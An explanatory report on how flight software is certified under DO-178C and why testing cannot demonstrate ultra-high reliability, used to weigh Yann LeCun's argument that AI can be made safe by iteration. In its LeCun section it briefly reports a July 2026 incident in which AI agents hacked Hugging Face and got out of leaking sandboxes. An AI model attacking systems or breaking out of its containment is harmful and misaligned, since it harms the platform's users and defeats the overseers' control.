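# Flight software certification and the argument that aviation shows AI can be made safe by iteration

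## What does aviation have to do with the argument over AI safety?

Flight software is the code that runs on an aircraft's computers. On a modern airliner it moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, regulates the engines and drives the pilots' displays, so some mistakes in it could kill everyone on board. Aviation authorities, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, approve the software as part of the aircraft before the aircraft carries passengers. This approval is called certification.

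Airliners often come up in the argument over AI safety. Some researchers fear that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control and do irreversible harm. Others reply that engineers have always made dangerous technologies safe by building them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, and that AI can be made safe the same way, with systems built, tested and released in steps. This report calls that view iterative AI safety.

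Aviation looks like a good example for the argument that AI can be made safe by iteration. In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, James Higgins, who studies air safety at the University of North Dakota, counts more than 89,000 airplane accidents since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, and about 185,000 deaths in civil aviation. He puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline today at less than 1 in 98 million (presumably per flight). People who cite aviation in the AI debate attribute this improvement to iteration.

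### What LeCun and Crawford say

The best-known person to make this argument is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. LeCun has written that making AI safe will be "a process of iterative refinement", as it was for cars and airplanes. He compares worrying now about how to control superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, nineteen years before a turbojet aircraft flew.

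On this view, safety comes from repeated correction, which cannot begin until there is a design to correct. This works only if the mistakes along the way are survivable. LeCun says they are: getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and airplanes have, but it will not wipe out humanity. He says engineers usually build a prototype, try it on a small scale, release it to a few users, fix the problems and then release it more widely, at which point governments regulate it and set safety standards.

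The fullest version of the comparison is in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*. LeCun said critics imagine that someone will switch on a superintelligent system and that one small error will be the end. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, putting a thousand people in it without testing it and hoping it doesn't blow up, which nobody would do. Airliners became very safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", LeCun said, and it is much easier to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail than to design one that doesn't. TIME's editors inserted a note into this answer saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made aviation safe.

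LeCun has since left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and founded a company called AMI Labs. He kept his opinion after July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling this and similar incidents "totally preventable." He blamed poor human oversight and bad system design, saying that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes (the sealed-off computing environments meant to contain them) had leaked. LeCun was treating the incidents as engineering defects, which are fixed by finding the part that failed and building it better.

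The comparison with jets came up again in Seoul on 12 October 2026. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports LeCun as saying that developing AI is safer than building jets, provided there are proper safety standards. LeCun added that AI advances gradually and in many fields at once, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. The remark is reported in translation, so its exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. But it goes further than the older statements, in which making AI safe was about as hard as making jetliners reliable. It also makes safety standards a condition, whereas in the older sequence they came at the end.

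However, David Robinson, formerly on OpenAI's safety staff, argued in *The Atlantic* that month that AI companies release powerful models first and add safeguards once problems appear. He said this trial-and-error approach needs rethinking now that the models are stronger (reported in 이, 2026, *AI 안전, 시행착오로 해결할 문제 아니다”…전 오픈AI 안전 담당자 경고*).

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, makes the historical half of the argument with more care. He writes that commercial aviation's record was "only achieved incrementally, iteratively, over decades". His main example is the Wright brothers, who took up flying after Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer, lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. They concluded that they needed to solve control before power, so they flew gliders for years before adding an engine. They sometimes flew a glider from the ground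 like a kite, and when they flew aboard one, they stayed low over soft sand. Because some of the published aerodynamic data were wrong, they built a wind tunnel and made their own measurements.

None of this made the Wright brothers safe. In 1908 Orville crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. But the brothers chose which risks to take, and Crawford offers them as a model of how to do that. Crawford does not say that the pattern carries over to AI, and leaves it to the experts in each field to judge how careful to be.

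### The Comet losses of 1953 and 1954

People who say that aviation learned from its crashes often have the de Havilland Comet in mind. This British aircraft became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers in May 1952. It flew much higher than the propeller airliners of the day, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. As a result, the fuselage expanded slightly and contracted again on every flight.

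On 2 May 1953 a Comet broke up in a storm soon after leaving Calcutta, killing 43 people. On 10 January 1954 another broke up in clear weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline, BOAC, stopped its Comet flights while engineers looked for a cause. They had little wreckage to examine and thought fire was the most likely cause, so they made dozens of modifications, many of them to protect against fire, and the aircraft went back into service on 23 March. The modifications had not fixed the problem, and sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

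Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a complete Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those the aircraft had actually made, the cabin split open beside an escape hatch. The cause was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow under repeated loads that are each too small to break the metal. Wreckage salvaged from the sea off Elba showed the same kind of failure. That aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples had made only 900.

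De Havilland had tested for this. By September 1953, after the Calcutta crash but before the two losses of 1954, its engineers had put a section of cabin through some 18,000 cycles of pressure, which looked like an ample margin. But they had earlier used the same section for a strength test, at about twice the normal pressure. The overload slightly stretched the metal at its most heavily stressed points, and when the pressure was released, the surrounding metal compressed those points, making them more resistant to fatigue cracking. This accidental strengthening let the section far outlast the aircraft it was supposed to represent. The designers had also underestimated the stress at the corners of the cabin's openings, which the Farnborough team put at around 70 percent of the metal's breaking strength.

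The popular claim that the Comet crashed because it had square windows is about half right. Stress did gather at the corners of openings in the cabin, including the passenger windows, and later Comets had rounder ones. But the court of inquiry under Lord Cohen, which reported in 1955, accepted that the break-up near Elba began at an opening in the cabin roof for a direction-finding radio aerial, not at a passenger window. The thin, highly stressed skin and the rivet holes near the opening's edge mattered as well as the shape of the corner. The popular account also tends to include the Calcutta loss, which an Indian inquiry had attributed to structural failure in violent weather. The Cohen inquiry dealt with the two losses of 1954, near Elba and Naples. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the inquiry could only conclude that the Elba explanation fitted that loss.

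De Havilland redesigned the aircraft with a thicker skin, and the Comet 4 entered service in 1958. The effect on other manufacturers' aircraft was larger. Manufacturers began testing whole fuselages for fatigue, using a separate specimen from the one for strength tests, and designers put more effort into structures that could hold together despite a crack until an inspector found it.

### What the word "iteration" covers

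Nearly everything in the Comet story would count as iteration, and so would the Wrights' gliders. The word is too broad for the argument, because aviation's safety has come from several sources that differ in who is exposed to harm while mistakes are being discovered.

Accident learning means changing designs or rules because an investigation found why people were killed or badly hurt, or why an aircraft was lost. The redesign of the Comet is one example. Higgins gives a more ordinary one, in which pilots sometimes forgot to lower the landing gear and landed on the aircraft's belly, so the industry installed warnings that alert the pilot when the gear is not safely down. Higgins calls this reactive process necessary but says it involves heavy losses. It also works only if investigators can find the cause, which they at first could not do after the Elba crash, and if the industry survives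 and the public is still willing to fly.

Incident learning works the same way, but it uses events and defects that didn't lead to an accident. Higgins dates the shift towards it in the United States to 1997, when airlines, unions and government bodies, including the FAA and NASA, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members agreed to share their data and not to compete on safety. Analysts used to open flight recorders only after a crash, but now they also study data from ordinary flights. If aircraft are approaching a runway too fast or badly lined up, analysts can see the trend before anyone lands badly. Pilots and other staff can also report problems anonymously and without punishment. Higgins wants AI companies to copy this by setting up a shared safety body and putting a button for reporting unsafe output in every AI product. He thinks the AI industry today resembles aviation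 in its early, more dangerous years.

Engineers also gather evidence before an aircraft enters service. They calculate, test, inspect and review the design, and an authority decides whether the result is good enough. For complex systems and their software, the planned form of this work is called development assurance. It produces evidence that a system was specified, built and checked well enough for the harm its failure could do. Engineers still repeatedly find and correct mistakes, but they do so on a test bench or on paper, where a mistake wastes time and money but does not endanger passengers. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the right check and carry it out properly. De Havilland did not run its long fatigue test on the Comet's cabin until the aircraft had been carrying passengers for more than a year, and even then the result was misleading.

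These sources of safety affect one another. The Comet crashes of 1954 changed what manufacturers test before an aircraft enters service, so a design approved in 1965 benefited from what was learned even if no aircraft of its type had ever crashed. That makes it hard to say how much each source contributed to aviation's safety. LeCun uses the example of an imaginary transatlantic jet to defend learning as we go, but the plan is foolish because nobody tests the jet before passengers board, so his example also relies on the need for evidence before service.

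### Faults, failures and requirements

A requirement is a written statement of what a system or its software must do. For example, an electric kettle with a small computer in it might have the requirement "switch off the heater when the water reaches 100 degrees Celsius."

A programmer writes code that switches off a kettle's heater when the sensor reads exactly 100.0. That is a fault, meaning a mistake or defect in the system. Usually nobody notices, because the reading passes through 100.0 on its way up. But if it jumps from 99.9 to 100.1, the kettle keeps boiling, and this wrong behaviour is a failure. Every kettle of that model has the fault when it leaves the factory, though most of them may never fail.

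Verification is checking that software meets its requirements. A colleague who reads the code against the requirement, or tests it with a reading of 100.1, will catch the mistake. Suppose the programmer corrects it and somebody takes the kettle to La Paz, in the Bolivian Andes, where water boils at about 88 degrees. The water never reaches 100, so the heater stays on and the kettle boils dry. Verification won't catch this fault, because the code meets the requirement and the requirement itself is wrong. Catching it takes validation, which is checking that the requirements are the right ones. To do that, somebody has to know, or think to ask, where people will use the kettle.

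Flight software is a test case for the argument that aviation shows AI can be made safe by iteration, because authorities approve the software mainly on evidence, gathered before it enters service, about how its makers specified, built and checked it. Whether the example supports or weakens that argument depends on how good the software's record is and how much of that record still comes from what engineers learned from accidents and incidents.

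## How is flight software approved before it carries passengers?

Approval starts with the aircraft and works down to the software. One example is the thrust reversers, panels on a jet engine that turn some of its thrust forwards to help the aircraft slow down after landing. Pilots command them with a lever, but on many airliners they open only if software determines that it is safe.

Most companies get flight software approved by following DO-178C, a document published jointly by RTCA, a US standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart. It replaced DO-178B, which dated from 1992, in 2012. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to meet the regulations, but not the only one, so a company can propose another method. In Europe, under *AMC 20-115D* (2017) from the European Union Aviation Safety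 Agency (EASA), the other method must make the software equally safe, and EASA has to approve it for each product. RTCA does not provide the text for free. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a study of certification standards, the researchers had to join RTCA to read it.

### From a hazard to a software level

Engineers first list the aircraft's functions and ask how each could fail. A function can stop working, work incorrectly, or act when it shouldn't. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, notes that the last two are often more serious than the first (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). For example, if the thrust reversers fail to open after landing, the aircraft needs more runway but still has brakes. If one opens in flight, it can slow one side of the aircraft so sharply that the pilots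 lose control.

Engineers then put each failure into one of five classes, according to the worst effect it could have. The class determines the software level, and the level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply. An objective is something the developers must show to be true. The definitions below follow the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its current guidance for large aircraft.

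| Failure class | What the failure could do | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Kill two or more people, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 66 | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a few people, or overload the crew so badly that they can't be relied on | B | 65 | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Cut safety margins significantly, add significantly to the crew's work, possibly injure people | C | 57 | 62 | 5 |
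| Minor | Cut safety margins slightly, cause some discomfort | D | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience people | E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DO-178B counts come from Rushby, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the DO-178C totals. In this example, the software that controls the reversers is Level A because it could contribute to a catastrophic failure. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E, for which DO-178C has no objectives.

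The class also limits how often the failure may happen. Minor failures may happen occasionally. For a catastrophic one, engineers must show that they don't expect it even once in the whole service life of all aircraft of that type, a probability the FAA puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, either. The hazard analysis might therefore lead engineers to add a separate lock to the reversers before anyone writes code, so that one wrong output from one computer cannot open them in flight.

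All of this depends on classifying each failure correctly, which takes judgement, especially about pilots. According to the FAA, nobody can yet put a usable number on the chance that a crew will make a mistake. The analysis may assume that pilots respond correctly if they would recognise the warning and the response would not overload them. The manufacturer is supposed to check such assumptions with pilots and human-factors specialists, and sometimes in a simulator. An assumption that is too generous can put a failure in too low a class, and the software then gets less scrutiny than it needs.

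Engineers used to find mistakes in a system by testing it exhaustively and inspecting it directly. This still works for simple systems, but with a complex one, engineers may be unable to identify every state it can be in, or there may be far too many tests to run. The FAA therefore asks for development assurance, and expects it to be more rigorous when the possible failure is worse.

### What the objectives ask for

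DO-178C's objectives cover planning, development, checking the results of each development stage, testing, checking the tests themselves, version control, quality assurance and dealing with the authority. Most objectives state what developers must achieve and leave the method to them. Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon of NASA worked through DO-178C for the FAA to spell out the reasoning behind it. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that the activities the standard describes are only suggestions, and a company may plan different ones if the authority agrees.

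Developers can therefore start writing code before they finish all the requirements. Some work in short cycles, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* adapts Scrum, a popular method for doing this, to DO-178C. Such iteration is normal in flight software, but developers have to meet every applicable objective for the version that goes into the aircraft.

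The objectives for checking high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, give a sense of how specific they are. There are seven, which *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists for one project. At Level D, developers must show that these requirements

- comply with the requirements for the whole system,
- are accurate and consistent, and
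- can be traced to the system requirements.

At Level C, the requirements must also be verifiable and follow the project's standards for writing requirements, and any algorithms in them must be accurate. At Level B, the requirements must also be compatible with the computer that will run the software.

The jump from Level D to Level C is bigger than these three extra objectives suggest. At Level D, developers must show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, but DO-178C has no objective for checking the source code, the text that programmers write. From Level C upwards, they must also check the detailed design and the source code.

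Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One requires a stricter measure of testing, called MC/DC. The other requires developers to check any machine code that matches nothing in the source code. A program called a compiler sometimes adds such instructions when it translates the source code into the machine code that the computer runs.

The larger difference between B and A is who does the checking. When an objective applies "with independence", someone other than the person who produced the work must check it, though the checker can work for the same company. At Levels C and D, independence is required only for quality assurance, where staff check that the project followed its own plans. At Level B it extends to much of the technical work, such as checking code against the detailed requirements, and at Level A it extends further. Holloway and Graydon conclude that everything Level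 A adds to Level B is meant to increase confidence in the evidence. Developers have to show the same things about the software at both levels.

### From requirements to code

*A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) describes the four development steps in DO-178. Developers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, turn those into low-level requirements and a software architecture, write source code from them, and load the resulting program onto the aircraft's computer. They check the result of each step, partly by comparing it with the result of the previous step.

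For the reversers, the system requirement might be that they must not open in flight. A simplified high-level requirement could then be:

*Permit reverse thrust only if there is weight on the wheels, and either the wheels are spinning or the aircraft's height is below a set limit.*

The two alternatives at the end are there because wheels can slide on a wet runway without spinning up. In that case, the height measurement gives a second indication that the aircraft has landed.

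Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. For example, one might define "spinning" as a wheel speed above a certain number of turns per second, and another might specify which sensor to read and how often.

DO-178C uses the term "derived requirements" for requirements that do not come from the level above, or that add behaviour the level above doesn't mention. For example, the weight sensor may flicker when the wheels touch the ground, so a software designer may add a requirement to ignore its signal until it has been steady for half a second. This is sensible, but nobody working on the aircraft as a whole asked for it, and it delays reverse thrust on every landing. Developers must therefore send derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the system, who can judge whether the delay matters.

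### Traceability, testing and control of versions

DO-178C relies heavily on traceability. Developers record which code carries out each requirement and which tests check it, with links in both directions. Following the links from requirements to code reveals any requirement that nobody programmed, such as a height limit with no code linked to it.

Following the links from code back to requirements reveals code that should not be there. Suppose an engineer added a line that opens the reversers on command, for use in the workshop, and forgot to remove it. The line works as intended, and no ordinary test would reveal it. But it links to no requirement, so the developers must either remove it or write one, which the safety assessors will then see.

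Testers also work from the requirements. A tester reads the rule for reverse thrust, works out what should happen in a given situation and compares this with what the program does. Tests based on the code would tend to confirm whatever the programmer had written, including mistakes. Some tests use normal inputs, while robustness tests use abnormal ones, such as a height reading below zero or a sensor that stops responding. Developers run some of the tests on the type of computer used on the aircraft, because a program can behave differently on another machine.

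This evidence is worth little unless it applies to the program installed in the aircraft. Developers therefore label every version of every requirement, test and piece of code, and only authorised versions of the software may be installed. They also log each problem so that it can't get lost, and control who may change what. They record which compiler they used because, as Holloway and Graydon point out, a different version of it might turn the same source code into slightly different machine code.

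Under the FAA's guidance on software, a company that changes approved software has to analyse what the change affects and repeat the checks that the analysis shows are needed. A small correction does not require repeating the whole approval process, but the company cannot release it to the fleet to find out whether it works.

### How much testing is enough?

A tester could write a hundred tests for the thrust reversers and still leave part of the code untested. Developers therefore run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the code run, a measure called coverage. The coverage standard gets stricter as the software level rises.

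The rule for reverse thrust can be written as A and (B or C):

- A: there is weight on the wheels.
- B: the wheels are spinning.
- C: the height is below the limit.

Engineers call A, B and C conditions, and the whole expression a decision. Each condition is true (T) or false (F), so there are eight combinations. TTF, for example, means A and B are true and C is false.

At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. If the program keeps the reversers locked unless the decision is true, the test TTF alone may be enough. At Level B, the decision as a whole must also come out both true and false, so the tester adds FTF. But both tests would still pass if the programmer had left out C.

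Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with three true-or-false conditions, testing four of the eight possible combinations can be enough.

| Test | A: weight on wheels | B: wheels spinning | C: height below limit | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Permitted |
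| FTF | False | True | False | Locked |
| TFF | True | False | False | Locked |
| TFT | True | False | True | Permitted |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. If the programmer had left out C, the program would keep the reversers locked in the TFT case and the test would fail.

The saving grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten independent conditions have 1,024 combinations, but as few as eleven tests can achieve MC/DC.

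Rushby sees three plausible purposes for this measure. The obvious one is to make testing thorough. It also forces the requirements to be detailed, because tests based on vague requirements cannot exercise every branch of the code. Finally, it exposes code that no requirement explains. If the programmer had added a fourth condition on a whim, tests based on the requirements would probably not show its effect, and the coverage results would reveal the gap.

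However, full MC/DC doesn't prove that the code is correct. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (A and B) or C. This program gives the right answer in all four tests, and each condition still changes the outcome by itself, so coverage is complete. But it also permits reverse thrust in the combination FFT, when there is no weight on the wheels, the wheels aren't turning and the height is below the limit, as in an aircraft about to land. A separate test of that situation would catch the mistake, and so should a colleague who compares the code with the requirement. With only three conditions, the tester could also run all eight combinations.

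Even testing all eight would not reveal a mistake in the rule itself. Suppose an aircraft lands in a strong crosswind and touches down on one side first. The wings still carry much of its weight, so the sensors don't register weight on the wheels for several seconds. A is false, and the reversers stay locked while the aircraft uses up runway. Every test passes, because the testers took the expected results from the same requirement. Validation is needed to catch the mistake, as it was with the kettle in La Paz.

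### Tools and mathematical proof

Developers use other software to generate code, run tests and measure coverage, and a fault in one of these tools could introduce a fault into the aircraft's software or hide one. If they rely on a tool to replace or automate a step and don't check its output, they must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted for that use. A companion document, DO-330, explains how to qualify a tool.

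The evidence required for a software tool depends on the harm the tool could do. A code generator can put a fault directly into a Level A program, so developers who want to use its output unchecked must qualify it about as rigorously as the program itself. A tool that only checks coverage can miss a fault but can't create one, so it needs less evidence. Developers usually test the machine code that the compiler produces instead of qualifying the compiler.

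Another companion document, DO-333, covers formal methods, in which engineers describe the software mathematically and prove that it has certain properties. A proof can cover every possible input, which tests usually can't. For the reversers, an engineer might try to prove that the program never permits reverse thrust without weight on the wheels. The proof would fail for the program with the misplaced brackets, and the proof tool could report FFT as the case that breaks the rule.

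Developers can use such proofs in place of some reviews and tests. They must still test the software on the real computer, because a proof about a mathematical description cannot show how the hardware behaves. They also can't use DO-333 alone, because the FAA treats it as a supplement to DO-178C.

### Who checks the work

The companies that build the software do most of the checking. Colleagues review each programmer's code, testers test it, and quality assurance staff check that everyone followed the plans. The authority then has to decide whether to trust the results, but it does not have enough engineers to follow every project closely.

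In the United States, the FAA relies on Designated Engineering Representatives, experienced engineers whom it approves to examine evidence on its behalf. They typically review a project when the plans are ready, during development, during verification and at the end. They often work for the company they are overseeing, which Rushby acknowledges can look like a conflict of interest. The argument for this arrangement is that these engineers may know the system much better than an outsider could, and that they make far more oversight possible. Rushby notes that European authorities, unlike the FAA, charge applicants for their services.

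The FAA can ask to see any of the evidence, but by default the company sends it only a small part, including the plan for getting the software approved and a final summary of the work. The FAA can also choose to stay out of the process, in which case the company meets the objectives for dealing with the authority just by producing the required documents. How much scrutiny a project gets also depends on the people involved. Holloway and Graydon mention that applicants report differences between assessors, and suggest this is partly because DO-178C seldom explains why an objective is there.

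Certification takes more time and money than any other part of developing safety-critical software, according to Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), whose *DesCert* project aims to automate some of the work.

Software gets its approval at the end, and only as part of a particular aircraft or engine. The FAA can authorise a piece of equipment separately, but somebody must still show that it is safe in the aircraft where it will be installed. This is because the software's level depends on how that aircraft uses it. A program that shows the aircraft's height might be a convenience in one cockpit, while in another the autopilot might depend on it. A company that wants to reuse an approved program must check that its old level is high enough for the new aircraft, review the problems found in earlier use, and deal with any that affect safety.

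### Correct software and safe software

DO-178C is about whether software meets its requirements, not whether it is safe. Holloway and Graydon argue that the two should not in general be treated as the same, but that doing so is reasonable in aviation because a separate process looks for hazards and is supposed to put everything necessary for safety into the requirements. If that process succeeds, software that meets its requirements is safe. Otherwise, developers who follow DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements.

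This division of labour suits systems that engineers can specify in advance. Holloway and Graydon question whether it will last, even for ordinary software. As software takes over more functions and becomes more closely connected to the rest of the aircraft, it may become too hard to assess the system's safety separately from the software.

Engineers can estimate how often a lock or a sensor on the reversers will fail, because many identical parts have worn out or broken before. They can then combine these estimates to see whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough. But they don't get such an estimate for the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the statement in DO-178C that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Engineers therefore cannot use a software level in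 the calculation as if it were a part's failure rate.

Software fails in situations that its developers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, and it will fail the same way whenever exactly the same situation occurs. Daniels and Tudor think this makes software failure rates misleading in most cases, though other researchers disagree.

Rushby calls the mismatch between aircraft safety targets and software objectives a conundrum. The safety targets limit how often failures occur, and they get stricter as the consequences get worse. The software objectives concern correctness, and higher levels just require developers to meet more of them. A Level A program has extensive evidence that it meets its requirements, but DO-178C gives no way to convert that evidence into an hourly failure rate.

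## Why are testing and flying hours not enough to prove software safe?

DO-178C gives no failure rate for software, so an engineer who wants one might run the program for a long time and count its failures. This works for software that may fail occasionally, but not when a failure could be catastrophic, because the allowed failure rate is then so low that a program could far exceed it and still pass any test a company could feasibly run.

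### Where the target of one in a billion comes from

The FAA's figure of about one in a billion per flight hour applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each way a failure in the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. Rushby reports two ways of arriving at the figure.

Suppose each of the 100 aircraft in a fleet flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten catastrophic failure conditions. If no catastrophe is to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, those 100 conditions together must occur less than once in 10 million hours, so each must occur less than once in a billion hours.

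The other starts from past accidents. The generation of aircraft before software became common had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. If new aircraft are to be as safe as the old ones, and this rate is divided equally among the same 100 failure conditions, each condition can occur at most once per billion hours.

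The accident record helped set the standard for the evidence engineers gather before an aircraft enters service. This differs from learning from accidents, because it doesn't depend on finding out why any aircraft crashed. But no one could measure how safe flying already was until people had flown and some had died.

Both calculations are rough because they assume 100 failure conditions, a round number rather than a count, and modern fleets are much larger than the one in the example. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, estimate that a modern aircraft type makes 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime. Over a billion hours, a failure condition that exactly met the target would occur once on average. Authorities still use the target as a guide to engineering judgement.

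The authorities don't ask companies to show that software meets the figure, though. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, objected to this exemption (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). They argued that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including mistakes in the software. But they showed why an authority couldn't simply enforce it.

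### How long the test would have to be

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli treat software failures as random events because flights present a program with situations in an unpredictable order. The program's failure rate is how often a situation it mishandles comes up in flight.

Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, and a tester wants to know the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini start with a tester who knows nothing about the program and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. A prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence.

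If the program fails λ times per hour on average, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). A long clean run therefore makes high rates harder to believe than low ones, and the weight on each rate becomes t·e^(−λt). The tester multiplies this weight by the chance of surviving s more hours at that rate, and adds up the results for all rates:

chance of s more clean hours = ∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

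In the slides *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby takes 100,000 hours as the feasible amount of testing for an aircraft system. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is 100,000/200,000, or one half. The chance of a billion more without one is 100,000/1,000,100,000, or about one in 10,000.

A tester would need to see the software run for a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years, before giving it even a 50 percent chance of running another billion hours without failure. A 95 percent chance would take nineteen times as long. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the 114,000 years to 114.

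Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached a similar result without using a prior. They set a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If ten copies were tested at once, a program that just met this target would take about 114,000 years on average to fail for the first time, and a single failure is too little data for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Simulated hours count only if the simulated flights resemble real ones, with each situation coming up about as often as it does in service, and if the testers can reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby call this very demanding even when the target is only one failure in a thousand uses. A company that ran a million simulated copies would collect a billion hours in six weeks, but if nobody thought to simulate a crosswind landing on one set of wheels, none of those hours would reveal that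 the thrust reversers stay locked.

A tester usually knows something about how a company developed its software, and Littlewood and Strigini call total ignorance unrealistic. They therefore tried a better-informed tester and an easier target, a 50 percent chance that the software would run for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the tester had to believe beforehand that the chance was already 46 percent, because 1,000 hours of testing without failure raised it by only four percentage points.

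### Why fixing faults does not close the gap

When a program fails, developers fix the fault and carry on, which is the kind of iteration LeCun describes. Researchers have built statistical models, called reliability growth models, that use the times between a program's failures to estimate how reliable it has become.

Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew nearly fourfold, so the fixes worked, but total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

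Software faults differ in how often they cause failures. Those that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so developers fix them early. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli measured how fast the failure rates of six experimental programs fell as programmers removed the first few faults, then assumed that the rates would keep falling at the same pace until each program met their target. For one program, this meant removing 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. The shortest time for any of the six was 45,000 years. The assumption of steady progress is optimistic because it ignores the chance that a fix introduces a new fault. In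 some large systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini, developers eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to reduce the program's reliability as to improve it.

Testing and fixing can take a program from bad to fairly good, but they cannot show that it fails less often than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if developers achieved such reliability, nobody would know until the software had been in service for a very long time.

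### Software that may be perfect

Yet authorities approve flight software before it has that service experience. A possible justification is that they rely on evidence about faults rather than failure rates. Reviews, traceability and requirements-based tests are all ways of looking for faults, and software without faults doesn't fail.

Rushby traces this idea to Littlewood and to Bertolino and Strigini's *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults* (1998). They call software perfect if it will never have a safety failure, however long it runs. This is a stronger claim than correctness, because correct software can still fail if its requirement is wrong, as it does in the kettle that boils dry in La Paz.

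Nobody can be certain that a complex program is perfect. But engineers can judge how likely it is, and that judgement limits the chance of failure:

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails, given imperfect)

The formula has no term for perfect software because such software has no chance of failing. It gives an upper limit on the chance of failure if the engineers use cautious estimates for both factors.

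Rushby gives the example of nuclear reactors, whose protection software has to act only when something goes wrong. Each such occasion is called a demand. Regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets P(imperfect) to 1, and typically want enough random testing to show that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. If they accepted that careful development had cut the chance of imperfection to one in ten, the tests would only need to show fewer than one failure in 100 demands. Multiplying the two probabilities would still give one in 1,000, and the testing would be much cheaper.

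According to Rushby, aviation certification instead treats imperfect software as certain to fail, so P(fails, given imperfect) is 1 and the probability of failure depends only on P(imperfect). This resolves the conundrum about software levels, at least in principle, because more evidence of correctness makes a dangerous fault, and therefore failure, less likely. But to reach one in a billion this way, engineers would need to be all but certain that the software is perfect, and Rushby doubts that DO-178B justifies anything near that confidence.

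Even a small chance that a safety analysis is wrong can raise the overall risk far above the analysis's estimate. Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

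### How much clean hours add

The FAA's rule covers the whole life of a fleet, so Rushby's slides consider the chance that software never fails during that life. If engineers are 95 percent confident that the software has no faults, this chance is at least 95 percent, however many hours the fleet flies.

This degree of confidence isn't enough by itself, because if authorities approved 20 aircraft types with it, they should expect one to have faulty software. Flying hours without a failure can reduce the remaining doubt, but how much depends on how often the software would fail if it were faulty, which nobody knows.

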